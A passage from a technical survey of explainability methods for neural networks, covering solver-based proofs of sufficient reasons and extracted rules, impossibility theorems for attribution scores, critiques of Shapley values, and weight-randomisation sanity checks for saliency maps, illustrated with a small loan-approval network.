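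Larger models can have too many reasons to list. Under a rule such as "at least 10 of these 20 conditions", an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 sufficient reasons. The auditor may then do better to check only whether any reason includes the address. That is also a hard problem, but Marques-Silva describes researchers solving it for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

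### Proving an extracted rule

A solver can also check the rules that an extraction program produces. If the rule "approve if income and no debt" is true of the network, then those two values are enough for approval, whatever the applicant's other values. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) similarly proves that in a rule-based model, when a rule applies to a case and never conflicts with another rule, its conditions are enough for the decision. If none of those conditions is redundant, they form a sufficient reason.

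Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that checking whether an if-then rule holds for every input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, which here is essentially an input that breaks the rule. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other problem in co-NP, and nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly.

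To prove the hardness, Wurm turns a famous logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The construction has four parts:

1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1.
2. Two groups of ReLU units compute "x is true" as 2x − 1 and "x is false" as 1 − 2x, with both results cut off below 0 and above 1.
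3. For each clause, further units add up its three terms and cut the sum off at 1.
4. With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause values − (q − 1)), which reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

A network can be built from any 3SAT puzzle so that the rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules would therefore be a fast way to solve every 3SAT puzzle.

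Wurm also shows why evidence against a rule is easy to check. The evidence can be a record of which ReLU units are on and which conditions hold. Once these are fixed, only linear conditions remain, and known methods solve them quickly. Finding the evidence is harder because there can be many on/off patterns. The loan network's two hidden units have four, but 50 hidden units can have up to about 10¹⁵.

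The same complexity result covers M-of-N rules and monotonicity rules, such as "gaining enough income never turns an approval into a refusal". An auditor can write such a rule without an extraction program. The loan network violates this one, because it approves applicant 001 and refuses 101.

A rule can be true but incomplete, like "approve if income and no debt" for the loan network. Wurm also studies whether a set of rules is exhaustive, meaning that it determines the output for every input, and whether its rules contradict each other. For the loan network, the auditor can add the rule "refuse everyone else" and have the solver check it. The solver would return 001 or 011 as a counterexample that the network approves, however rare such applicants were in the records.

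*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a program that combines rule extraction with proof. The program runs a dataset through a network and records the values of the units in one layer, or just whether each unit is on or off. A decision tree then learns which patterns go with which output. The program keeps the branches that are right for every training example they cover, and sends the one that covers the most examples to Marabou, a solver for neural networks.

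Gopinath and colleagues used the solver Marabou to prove a rule about when a small network classifies a handwritten digit as 5. The proof took 15 seconds, and the rule covered 4,332 training images. But its conditions are on the network's last layer, which has ten units, one per digit. The rule requires unit 5 to be above 2,202 and every other unit except 9 to be below 1,779. So for eight of the nine other digits, the rule is just that the network outputs 5 when 5 has the highest score.

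A rule for the digit 2 used an earlier layer of 32 units, which makes it more informative and harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that images satisfying the rule could not be classified as any digit from 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

Prophecy limits each proof to images in which every pixel and unit stays within the range found among the training images that support the rule. If the proof fails, the program narrows the limits to the unit values of a single image. If that fails too, it narrows them to the image itself, where the proof is certain to succeed. An auditor therefore needs to know which attempt succeeded. A proved rule about hidden units does not identify the pixels that produce the pattern, but Prophecy can search for them by freeing one pixel at a time.

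For larger models, Gopinath and colleagues tested rules only on samples. They extracted rules from one layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 263,168 values per image. Rules that predicted when CLIP would classify an image correctly were right every time on the training images but only 67% of the time on new ones. Rules that predicted mistakes were right only 36% of the time on new images.

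### Proofs that hold only near the input

According to Marques-Silva, researchers first computed unrestricted sufficient reasons for neural networks in 2019 and have made no observable progress since. Most newer work therefore proves a weaker result, in which the free inputs can move only within a chosen distance ε of their actual values. For images, this usually means each free pixel can become only slightly lighter or darker.

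*Small* changes to the pixels outside the explanation, even in combination, cannot affect the decision while the explanation's own pixels stay fixed. If a network relies on a watermark, erasing it might reverse the decision while slight changes to its brightness do nothing. The explanation could then omit every pixel of the watermark.

In the loan network, distance can be measured by the number of answers that differ. If at most one answer may change, the only refusal near applicant 111 is 101, so {D} is the only sufficient reason and the district is no longer part of the explanation. If two answers may change, the district returns because applicant 010, who is also refused, is now near enough to count.

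An explanation can even be empty. If each of applicant 111's three values may fall by up to 0.2, the income and no-debt values still add up to at least 1.6, h2 stays off, and the score is at least 0.1. The decision cannot change, so no input has to stay fixed. This kind of explanation reveals less about a network the more robust it is.

The distances in published experiments are small. Bassan and colleagues used 0.01 for handwritten digits and traffic signs, and 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because they found that network not very robust. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Such a file can't store changes that small, so the only ordinary image the proof covers is the original.

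Even so, a proof can be much more reliable than sampling. Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors, a popular program that looks for sufficient sets by trying random changes. Within the same small distances, its sets were actually sufficient for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. In the remaining cases, the random changes had missed rare combinations that reverse the decision. A solver searches for such combinations systematically.

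### Larger networks

Checking one set of fixed pixels is hard, and the deletion algorithm needs a check for every pixel. Bassan and colleagues make the checks faster with abstraction, which shrinks the network by merging hidden units that behave similarly. The smaller network calculates with ranges wide enough to cover the error from merging, so it outputs a range for each class instead of a single score. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is higher than every other class's highest score, the original network's decision cannot change while those pixels stay fixed.

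If the ranges overlap, the program takes an input that seems to change the decision and runs it through the original network. If the decision changes there too, the pixel must stay fixed. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again, a step called refinement. In one example with three inputs, fixing only the third gave overlapping ranges of 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2, the predicted class. With fewer units merged, the ranges narrowed to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. They no longer overlapped, which proved that fixing the third input was enough to guarantee the decision.

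Bassan and colleagues compared this method with plain deletion. Their digit network had several layers of 200 units, and their CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks each had two convolutional layers followed by layers of up to 128 units. The table gives the average number of pixels in the explanation under a time limit of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs, and the average time to finish without a limit.

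| Images | Pixels per image | Explanation size, deletion | Explanation size, with abstraction | Time, deletion | Time, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 409 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 449 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1,024 | 502 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Abstraction roughly halved the size of some explanations, but explaining a traffic sign still took almost three hours. Explanation sizes also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 234 pixels for traffic signs.

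Testing pixels one at a time is slow, but freeing several at once is risky. For applicant 111, for example, freeing either income or the district alone is safe, but freeing both is not. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates the predicted class's lead over each rival and an upper limit on how much each pixel could reduce that lead. It can free a group of pixels together if, for every rival, their limits add up to no more than the lead.

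For example, suppose the lead is 10 over one rival class and 20 over another. Changing pixel A could reduce these leads by up to 2 and 8, pixel B by up to 7 and 4, and pixel C by up to 3 and 3. FAME frees C first because it could remove at most 30% of either lead, compared with 40% for A and 70% for B. It then frees A, since A and C together reduce the leads by at most 5 and 11. Adding B would raise the first total to 12, which exceeds the lead of 10, so B stays fixed. FAME then recalculates the limits while restricting how many more pixels may change at once. The resulting limits are tighter and often allow it to free more pixels.

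Because the limits are conservative, some pixels may stay fixed unnecessarily. Boumazouza and colleagues can remove these with VeriX+, an earlier program that uses an exact solver. They compared VeriX+ alone with the combination on four small networks, two of which were fully connected with 20 hidden units each.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
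| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

The combination was faster in every case, though only barely in the first, and its explanations were shorter for three of the four networks. The averages include only images whose classification could change within the chosen distance, since the others need no fixed pixels.

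Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small changes. It has five convolutional layers and shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. The exact method ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor. More than half of the image remained in the proved explanation, with no guarantee that all of it was needed. The full procedure adds a final step that can only free more pixels, yet *FAME* reports an average of 241 freed pixels for it and does not explain the drop.

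Even ResNet-2B is tiny compared with the image classifiers and language models that companies use. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) states that difficulty scaling up severely limits the use of such explanations. It presents a faster algorithm and a definition that allows for questions the solver cannot settle in practice. Its experiments, too, cover only ReLU networks without loops, and according to the paper, other designs will probably need better solvers.

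### Which inputs count as possible?

A single counterexample is enough to reject a reason, even if no such case could exist. Suppose the auditor of the loan network lets income, a yes-or-no input, take any value between 0 and 1. With no debt and district A fixed, an income of 0.5 gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0. The score is 0, so the network refuses the loan. The solver would now reject {D, P} and leave {I, D} as the only sufficient reason for applicant 111, so an impossible case would have removed the district from the explanation.

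This can easily happen, because many fast methods work with continuous ranges. Boumazouza and colleagues suggest representing a yes/no input by the interval from 0 to 1. FAME would then never certify a false reason, but it could miss a true one.

Impossible cases can also make an input look more important than it is, as they can with removal methods. If a sufficient reason includes a person's age, one of the two cases that prove age has an effect may describe a person who could not exist.

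PyXAI, a program that explains models built from decision trees, lets users supply "theories", as its *Release Notes* call them, to rule out impossible combinations. An auditor has to check these theories too. If a lender declared that applicants like 010 do not exist, every remaining applicant with no debt would get the loan. {D} would then become the only sufficient reason for 111, and the explanation would again leave out the district.

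### Reading and trusting a proof

A person may learn very little from a list of 204 pixels, even if the list is provably sufficient. The proof doesn't identify the object or pattern that the pixels form, so the auditor has to interpret them, much as they would a saliency map.

Explanations that fix exact values can also be too narrow. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues compare several forms of explanation on a small network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4. For the input (1, 1, 3), a sufficient reason is "x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3". An explanation with intervals is "x₁ is at least 1 and x₃ is at least 3". A more general one, "x₁ + x₃ is at least 4", covers many more cases and shows that one input can make up for the other. Kolárik and colleagues derive such conditions from the solver's proof, but warn that the more general ones are harder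 to read. A sum over hundreds of pixels would be no clearer than the network's weights.

The form of an explanation can affect whether anyone notices a problem with the model. PyXAI's *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* describes a model that recommends a medicine to patients who are over 5 and are either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated patient of 25, the usual definition gives one sufficient reason, "age is 25", which sounds harmless. PyXAI instead uses the tests inside the model and finds two reasons, "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". A doctor who knows that the medicine is unsuitable for children would see at once that the limit of 5 is too low.

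The program that produces the proof may contain errors. In 2025, Huang, Izza and colleagues reported that PyXAI had returned many incorrect or unnecessarily long explanations. PyXAI's developers confirmed and fixed one bug, in which the program handled tied votes in random forests wrongly and sometimes gave explanations that were not sufficient. They attributed most of the other discrepancies to different definitions and to tests that had left out the theories about impossible cases. The dispute concerns tree models, not neural networks, but it shows that an auditor needs to know exactly which statement a program is supposed to have proved.

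Contrastive explanations are easier to check than sufficient reasons. If a program finds that changing income and district would reverse the approval of applicant 111, anyone can submit applicant 010 and see that it is refused. The claim that "no debt and district A" is always enough covers every possible applicant with those values, which for a large network is too many to test. The auditor has to trust the solver, repeat the proof with a different one, or use a solver that records each step for an independent program to check.

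## Theorems on what attribution scores can show

Several theorems show that certain conclusions from attribution scores are unsafe, whichever method in a broad family produced the scores. Each theorem has premises, and an auditor has to check whether they fit the model and the question.

### Different models with the same score

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for rich classes of models, no attribution method that is both complete and linear can reliably show how a model responds when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. This response matters to a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help, or to a hospital that wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature's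 score depends only on its own function.

The proof treats the auditor's job as a statistical test. The auditor sees only the scores and must decide between two kinds of model, such as models that ignore the watermark and models that respond to it. Specificity is the lowest chance of clearing a model that ignores it, over all such models. Sensitivity is the lowest chance of catching a model that responds to it. The theorem states that

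specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An auditor can reach the limit by ignoring the scores and guessing. For example, accusing 30% of models at random gives a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%.

For example, suppose a lender's score depends only on income, measured in thousands. The applicant earns 50 and the baseline income is 0. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the output at 50 minus the output at 0. Model A's output rises steadily. Model B's output rises to 6 at an income of 40 and then falls. Model C matches model A from 40 upwards but has a higher output at 0.

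| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 50 | Attribution to income | Effect of earning slightly more than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | raises the output |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 | lowers the output |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | raises the output |

Models A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways. Models A and C respond identically near the applicant, yet income scores 3 in one and 0 in the other. The general proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour near the input, then changes the function farther away to give the attribution any chosen value. Adding features doesn't help, because the changed function can ignore them, in which case they all score 0 and the auditor learns nothing from them.

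The theorem applies only if the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood and the class of models is flexible enough to include the bent functions. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The proof also assumes that inputs vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it does not cover the loan network, whose yes/no inputs leave no room for behaviour "further away".

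The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. It can show whether a model responds to small enough changes in a feature, since a slope is by definition the effect of a tiny change. How small the changes must be depends on the distance to the nearest bend in the model's function. Completeness instead ties a score to the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that complete scores cannot depend only on a ReLU network's local weights. Within one linear piece, the local weights stay the same but the output changes, and complete scores have to change with it.

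### Worst cases and ordinary networks

One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case. It defines specificity and sensitivity by the least favourable model of each kind, so a test could be right about nearly every network people train and still fail by this standard. Statisticians use the same standard for ordinary hypothesis tests, but an auditor wants to know how often scores mislead in practice.

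Bilodeau and colleagues first considered a simple family of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They reported that the attribution for the output at x = 1 has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

For example, let n be 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope at 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution is (a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.78. When a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens in about 31% of draws, the attribution is negative even though raising x would raise the output. But the failure rate depends heavily on the baseline. The published condition requires only that the baseline's average xⁿ lie between 0.5 and 1, which is not quite enough. A single baseline at 0.75 meets this condition, but the sign is then wrong in only about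 2% of draws.

On each of eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples. Five datasets were tables, including credit approvals and wine origins, and three were collections of small images. To measure one feature's actual effect, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising the feature was better than lowering it and if the output was unusually sensitive to it.

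Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of average values generally did worse than one of minimum values, though nobody could have known this in advance. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

These results largely answer the objection for small networks and questions about single features in tabular data. The image results are weaker evidence. Gradients also failed on images, although the theorem doesn't apply to them, so something else must have made the task hard. The researchers tested ten sampled pixels at a time, each individually, whereas people who read saliency maps usually look at regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments didn't test any. The Shapley values were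 also estimated from samples, so some of their errors may be sampling error.

Some attribution scores divide the difference between a network's output for an input and its output for a baseline among the input's features. These scores don't predict how the output would change if a feature changed.

### Querying the model directly

An auditor can find out what happens when a feature changes by changing it and checking the model's output. In the income example, submitting applications with incomes of 49 and 51 would be enough to distinguish model A from model B.

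Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries such a test needs. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the auditor wants to detect a response of at least ε within a range of width δ. With n random queries in that range, the test never accuses a model that ignores the feature, and its chance of catching one that responds is

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

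The limit L is essential because without it, a model's response could lie in a gap too narrow for any query to find. If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of finding the response, so five queries detect 92% of such models.

Testing several features together takes many more queries. For ten pixels of a watermark, with the same values of L, ε and δ, Bilodeau and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and at that rate 20 pixels would take about 200 million. An auditor who suspects a specific watermark can use far fewer queries by erasing it and comparing the two outputs, but that only tests the change the auditor thought of. Auditors also rarely know L for a real network, so the guarantee may depend on a guessed value.

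### Rankings that change with retraining

Many reports list features in order of importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that such a ranking cannot have all of three properties when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
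- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with scores adding up.

"Faithful" has a narrow meaning here, since the attributions themselves may not reflect what the model computed.

The proof's only premise is that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose a lender records salary and total income, which are nearly identical for most applicants. One network may rely on salary and another on total income, and both may predict equally well. A complete ranking must put one of the features first, say salary. If the ranking is also stable, it must put salary first for both networks, which is unfaithful to the network that relies on total income.

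Caraker and colleagues justify the premise by symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model gives another model that predicts equally well, with the two importance scores swapped. If training is also equally likely to produce either model, any fixed ranking of the pair disagrees with half of the models. They also proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The core result assumes only this premise, but the auditor still has to test whether it holds for a particular dataset.

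It often does hold. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models made of decision trees on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, at least one correlated pair changed order in more than 10% of the models. On breast cancer records, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. But correlation alone does not make a pair unstable. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important, and none of the three correlated pairs in a dataset of 32,581 real loans was unstable.

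Across 20 neural networks trained on the breast cancer records, 87% of all feature pairs had unstable orders, compared with 37% for the tree models. Randomness in estimating the Shapley values explains little of this instability. Repeating the estimates for a single network produced unstable orders for only 11% of pairs. Differences between test sets explain more. The main experiments used a new test set for each model, and keeping it fixed reduced the figure for trees from 37% to 23%.

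In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of 6,602 refused applicants.

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models and averages their importance scores. Interchangeable features end up tied, so the ranking is stable because it no longer orders every pair. On artificial data, averaging 25 models cut the rate of order changes from 16–19% to 3–4%. For the two tumour measurements, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. It fell to zero with 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so every average used the same ones and could not vary. The researchers' formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models.

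Averaging can also misdescribe an individual network, because it shows what the training procedure tends to produce. Suppose postcode and average local income carry almost the same information, and a lender's network relies on postcode alone. The two may tie in an average over 25 retrained networks, even though the lender's network did not use income. Caraker and colleagues conclude that an audit for discrimination through such a proxy can amount to a coin flip. That is true when auditors examine separately trained models, but two auditors who calculate exact scores for the same network, with the same method and baseline, will get the same ranking.

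### Stable scores and useful advice

People who receive a bad decision often want recourse, meaning changes they could realistically make to get a better one. They might also expect similar people to receive similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that for some models no attribution method can provide both.

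The definition of recourse is lenient. The scores, read as a direction in which to change the inputs, must point towards some change that is within the person's reach and improves the result enough. If several directions work, the scores may point in any of them, and if none works, the scores can be anything. Robustness means that the scores are continuous, so they never jump when the input changes slightly.

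One input and the function f(x) = x² are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose people can move x by at most 2 and want to raise the output by at least 1. Anyone at or below 0.75 can succeed by moving left, and anyone at or above −0.75 can succeed by moving right. Below −0.75 only moving left works, so the score must be negative, and above 0.75 it must be positive. A continuous score must therefore equal 0 somewhere in between. At that point it gives no direction, although moving either way would succeed.

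SmoothGrad fails in this way. Fokkema and colleagues calculated that its score for this function is 2x, which is 0 for someone at 0. They also give a more practical example, a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For a rejected picture with almost no contrast, the gradient-based maps were 0 everywhere and the other methods gave nearly uniform maps. Neither result helped, although darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable.

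Methods that search for the nearest successful change always provide recourse, so their advice sometimes has to change abruptly between similar inputs. If a model refuses everyone inside a circle, a person just left of the centre should move left, and a person just right of it should move right. Two almost identical people correctly get opposite advice.

For auditors, this weakens the faithfulness test that expects similar explanations for similar inputs, since a difference may come from the model's own boundary. The conflict doesn't arise if the accepted cases form a convex region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two accepted cases is also accepted. The nearest successful change is then both useful and continuous. Fokkema and colleagues suggest listing all the directions that work instead of choosing one, which makes sudden jumps easier to avoid.

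### Shapley values and sufficient reasons

Shapley values can conflict with sufficient reasons even when calculated exactly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, trace the problem to the usual way of assigning a value to each set of inputs, which is to fix those inputs and average the model's output over the possible values of the others.

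The loan network has this problem. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the value of a set of features for applicant 111 is the share of applicants matching 111 on those features who get the loan. If that share is 1, the set is enough for approval.

| Inputs held fixed | Share approved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Income | 0.5 |
| No debt | 0.75 |
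| District A | 0.75 |
| Income, no debt | 1 |
| Income, district A | 0.5 |
| No debt, district A | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

The Shapley values are (0, 0.375, 0.125), the same as for the raw loan score. Income gets 0 even though it belongs to the sufficient reason {I, D}, because what it gains when added to "no debt" cancels what it loses when added to "district A".

Létoffé and colleagues give a starker example. A model with two yes/no inputs returns 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it returns 1.5 if the second input is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0. For the case (1, 1), the first input alone determines the output, yet its Shapley value is 0, while the second input's is 0.25.

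*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists the ways exact Shapley values can rank inputs that belong to no sufficient reason above inputs that belong to one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which the input with the largest value, ignoring signs, belongs to no sufficient reason. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur with any number of yes/no inputs, but does not establish how common they are.

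These results count as errors only if importance means belonging to a sufficient reason. Shapley values measure how the average output shifts as inputs become known, which can be useful to an auditor. For applicant 110, whose only sufficient reason leaves out the district, the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.375, −0.125). The negative value shows that living outside district A counts against applicants on average. When inputs vary independently, as they do here, a nonzero exact value proves that the model responds to that input somewhere, but a value of 0 does not prove that the model ignores the input, as the income example shows.

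Marques-Silva blames the way sets of inputs are valued, so *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley formula but gives a set the value 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. The idea comes from measures of voting power, in which a group of voters either has enough votes to win or doesn't. An input's score is then the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which adding it makes the set sufficient.

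For applicant 111, no debt does this in four of the six orders, and income and district A do it in one each. The repaired scores are therefore (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), and income no longer gets 0. For applicant 110 they are (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the district gets 0 and the clue about it is lost. An auditor who wants to know what fixed this decision should prefer the repaired scores, but the original ones can still help to find inputs that matter for other people.

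The repair also treats all insufficient sets alike, even when some leave far more ways to reverse the decision than others. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) therefore proposes two more scores, which measure how well each input rules out cases with a different decision.

Calculating any of these scores exactly for a large network takes a lot of computation. Marques-Silva describes a faster alternative that works from samples of the model's behaviour. A set then counts as sufficient if no case in the sample contradicts it, so leaving a rare group out of the sample can change the scores without anyone noticing.

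## Tests that randomise the network or remove inputs

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a decision by an ordinary large network, so researchers cannot check a saliency map against it. They can instead test what should happen if the map is faithful. A map that describes a particular network should change when researchers randomise its learned weights. If the map has found the inputs that matter, removing those inputs should affect the output more than removing others. Both tests are easy to run, but researchers have argued since 2018 about what the results mean.

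### Destroying what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked back to the input, drawing a new map after each step. In a separate run, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others. They tested Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 blocks, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

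Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of those images. Such a network can only memorise the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't show how images relate to their labels. In the authors' example, CT scans are randomly assigned diagnoses, and an explanation that stays the same after the shuffle could not have explained what connects a scan to its diagnosis.

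| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | highlights become more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | map hardly changes | map still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | outline of the object remains, signs change | outline of the object remains, signs change |

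Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to make it sharper, also failed the weight test.

The results in the last row come from the multiplication by the input. When the gradient is random, the product is the image times random numbers, and the image shows through. On Inception v3, a bird was still recognisable in the Integrated Gradients maps after several blocks of random weights. The numbers had changed much more than the picture. With signs included, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. (Rank correlation is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

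Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. Using a network with a single filter, they traced the resemblance to convolution. In that network, a pixel's slope depends only on which nearby units are on. The pattern of active units is the same across uniform areas but changes at edges, so edges stand out in the map.

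The effect appears in a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 when the network adds up one unit, ReLU(right − left − 0.5), for each pair of neighbours. Only the unit at the jump from 0 to 1 is on, so the gradient is (0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0). Filter weights of 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1 would give (0, 0, −3, 3, 0, 0), which looks identical once software has scaled the map. Both maps show where the brightness changes, but a person who sees a bird's outline light up may conclude that the network recognised the bird.

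### Signs, tasks and noise

An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had claimed more broadly that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in a paper with the same title preceded by *A Note about*. They attributed this result to two choices in the analysis.

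Taking absolute values raised the correlation between the scores from trained and random networks, because it treats evidence for a class and evidence against it alike. Counting pixels that always score 0 raised it too. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of 0 in any network, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. Sundararajan and Taly showed that two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their places. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between trained and random networks dropped to about 0.4. Even that much comes from using the same digit image, since multiplying one digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives a correlation of about 0.42. Keeping the signs reduced the original correlation to 0.

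The loan network shows how much the signs matter. Suppose an auditor randomises its last layer and draws a weight of −2 for h1 and 3 for h2. Applicant 111's score becomes −2.5, so the network now refuses the loan, and the gradient changes from (1, 1, 0) to (−2, −2, 0). If the auditor drops the signs and scales each map so that its largest value is 1, both maps become (1, 1, 0). The auditor would then conclude that the gradient ignores the weights, although the gradient describes both networks correctly.

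Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown Integrated Gradients to be trustworthy. Their reply covers one method and one set of images, and it doesn't defend guided backpropagation. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues took the reply into account by reporting correlations with and without signs.

A defence of guided backpropagation came from Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and so may a map for a random one. The two maps can then match even if the method is sensitive to the weights. In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model has learned and which images the test uses. They therefore average the difference between the maps over several tasks t that could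 have included the same image x:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [ S(x; trained on t) − S(x; random) ] · Pr(t | x)

where S is the saliency map. The original test uses only one natural task, for which the difference may be close to zero.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image that a random network would not favour. In one, half of the digit images were missing their bottom half, and the network had to identify which. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and separate networks were trained to identify the digit or the shape. In a third, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both produced maps for the trained networks that differed clearly from those for random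 networks, and in the tasks with two objects both methods highlighted the relevant one.

This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but it doesn't make the method safe for the ordinary tasks on which it failed. If a trained and a random network produce the same map of a digit, an auditor cannot tell from the map which network made it, even if the map is correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that a test both methods pass on suitable tasks may be too weak to choose between them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a pattern closer to the original one, in which all methods that leave the gradients unmodified on the backward pass were sensitive to random weights.

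Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from conflicting results between tests. Using three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were much better at finding influential regions than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the weight-randomisation test, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three of those methods.

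Part of the reason is the way researchers compare maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

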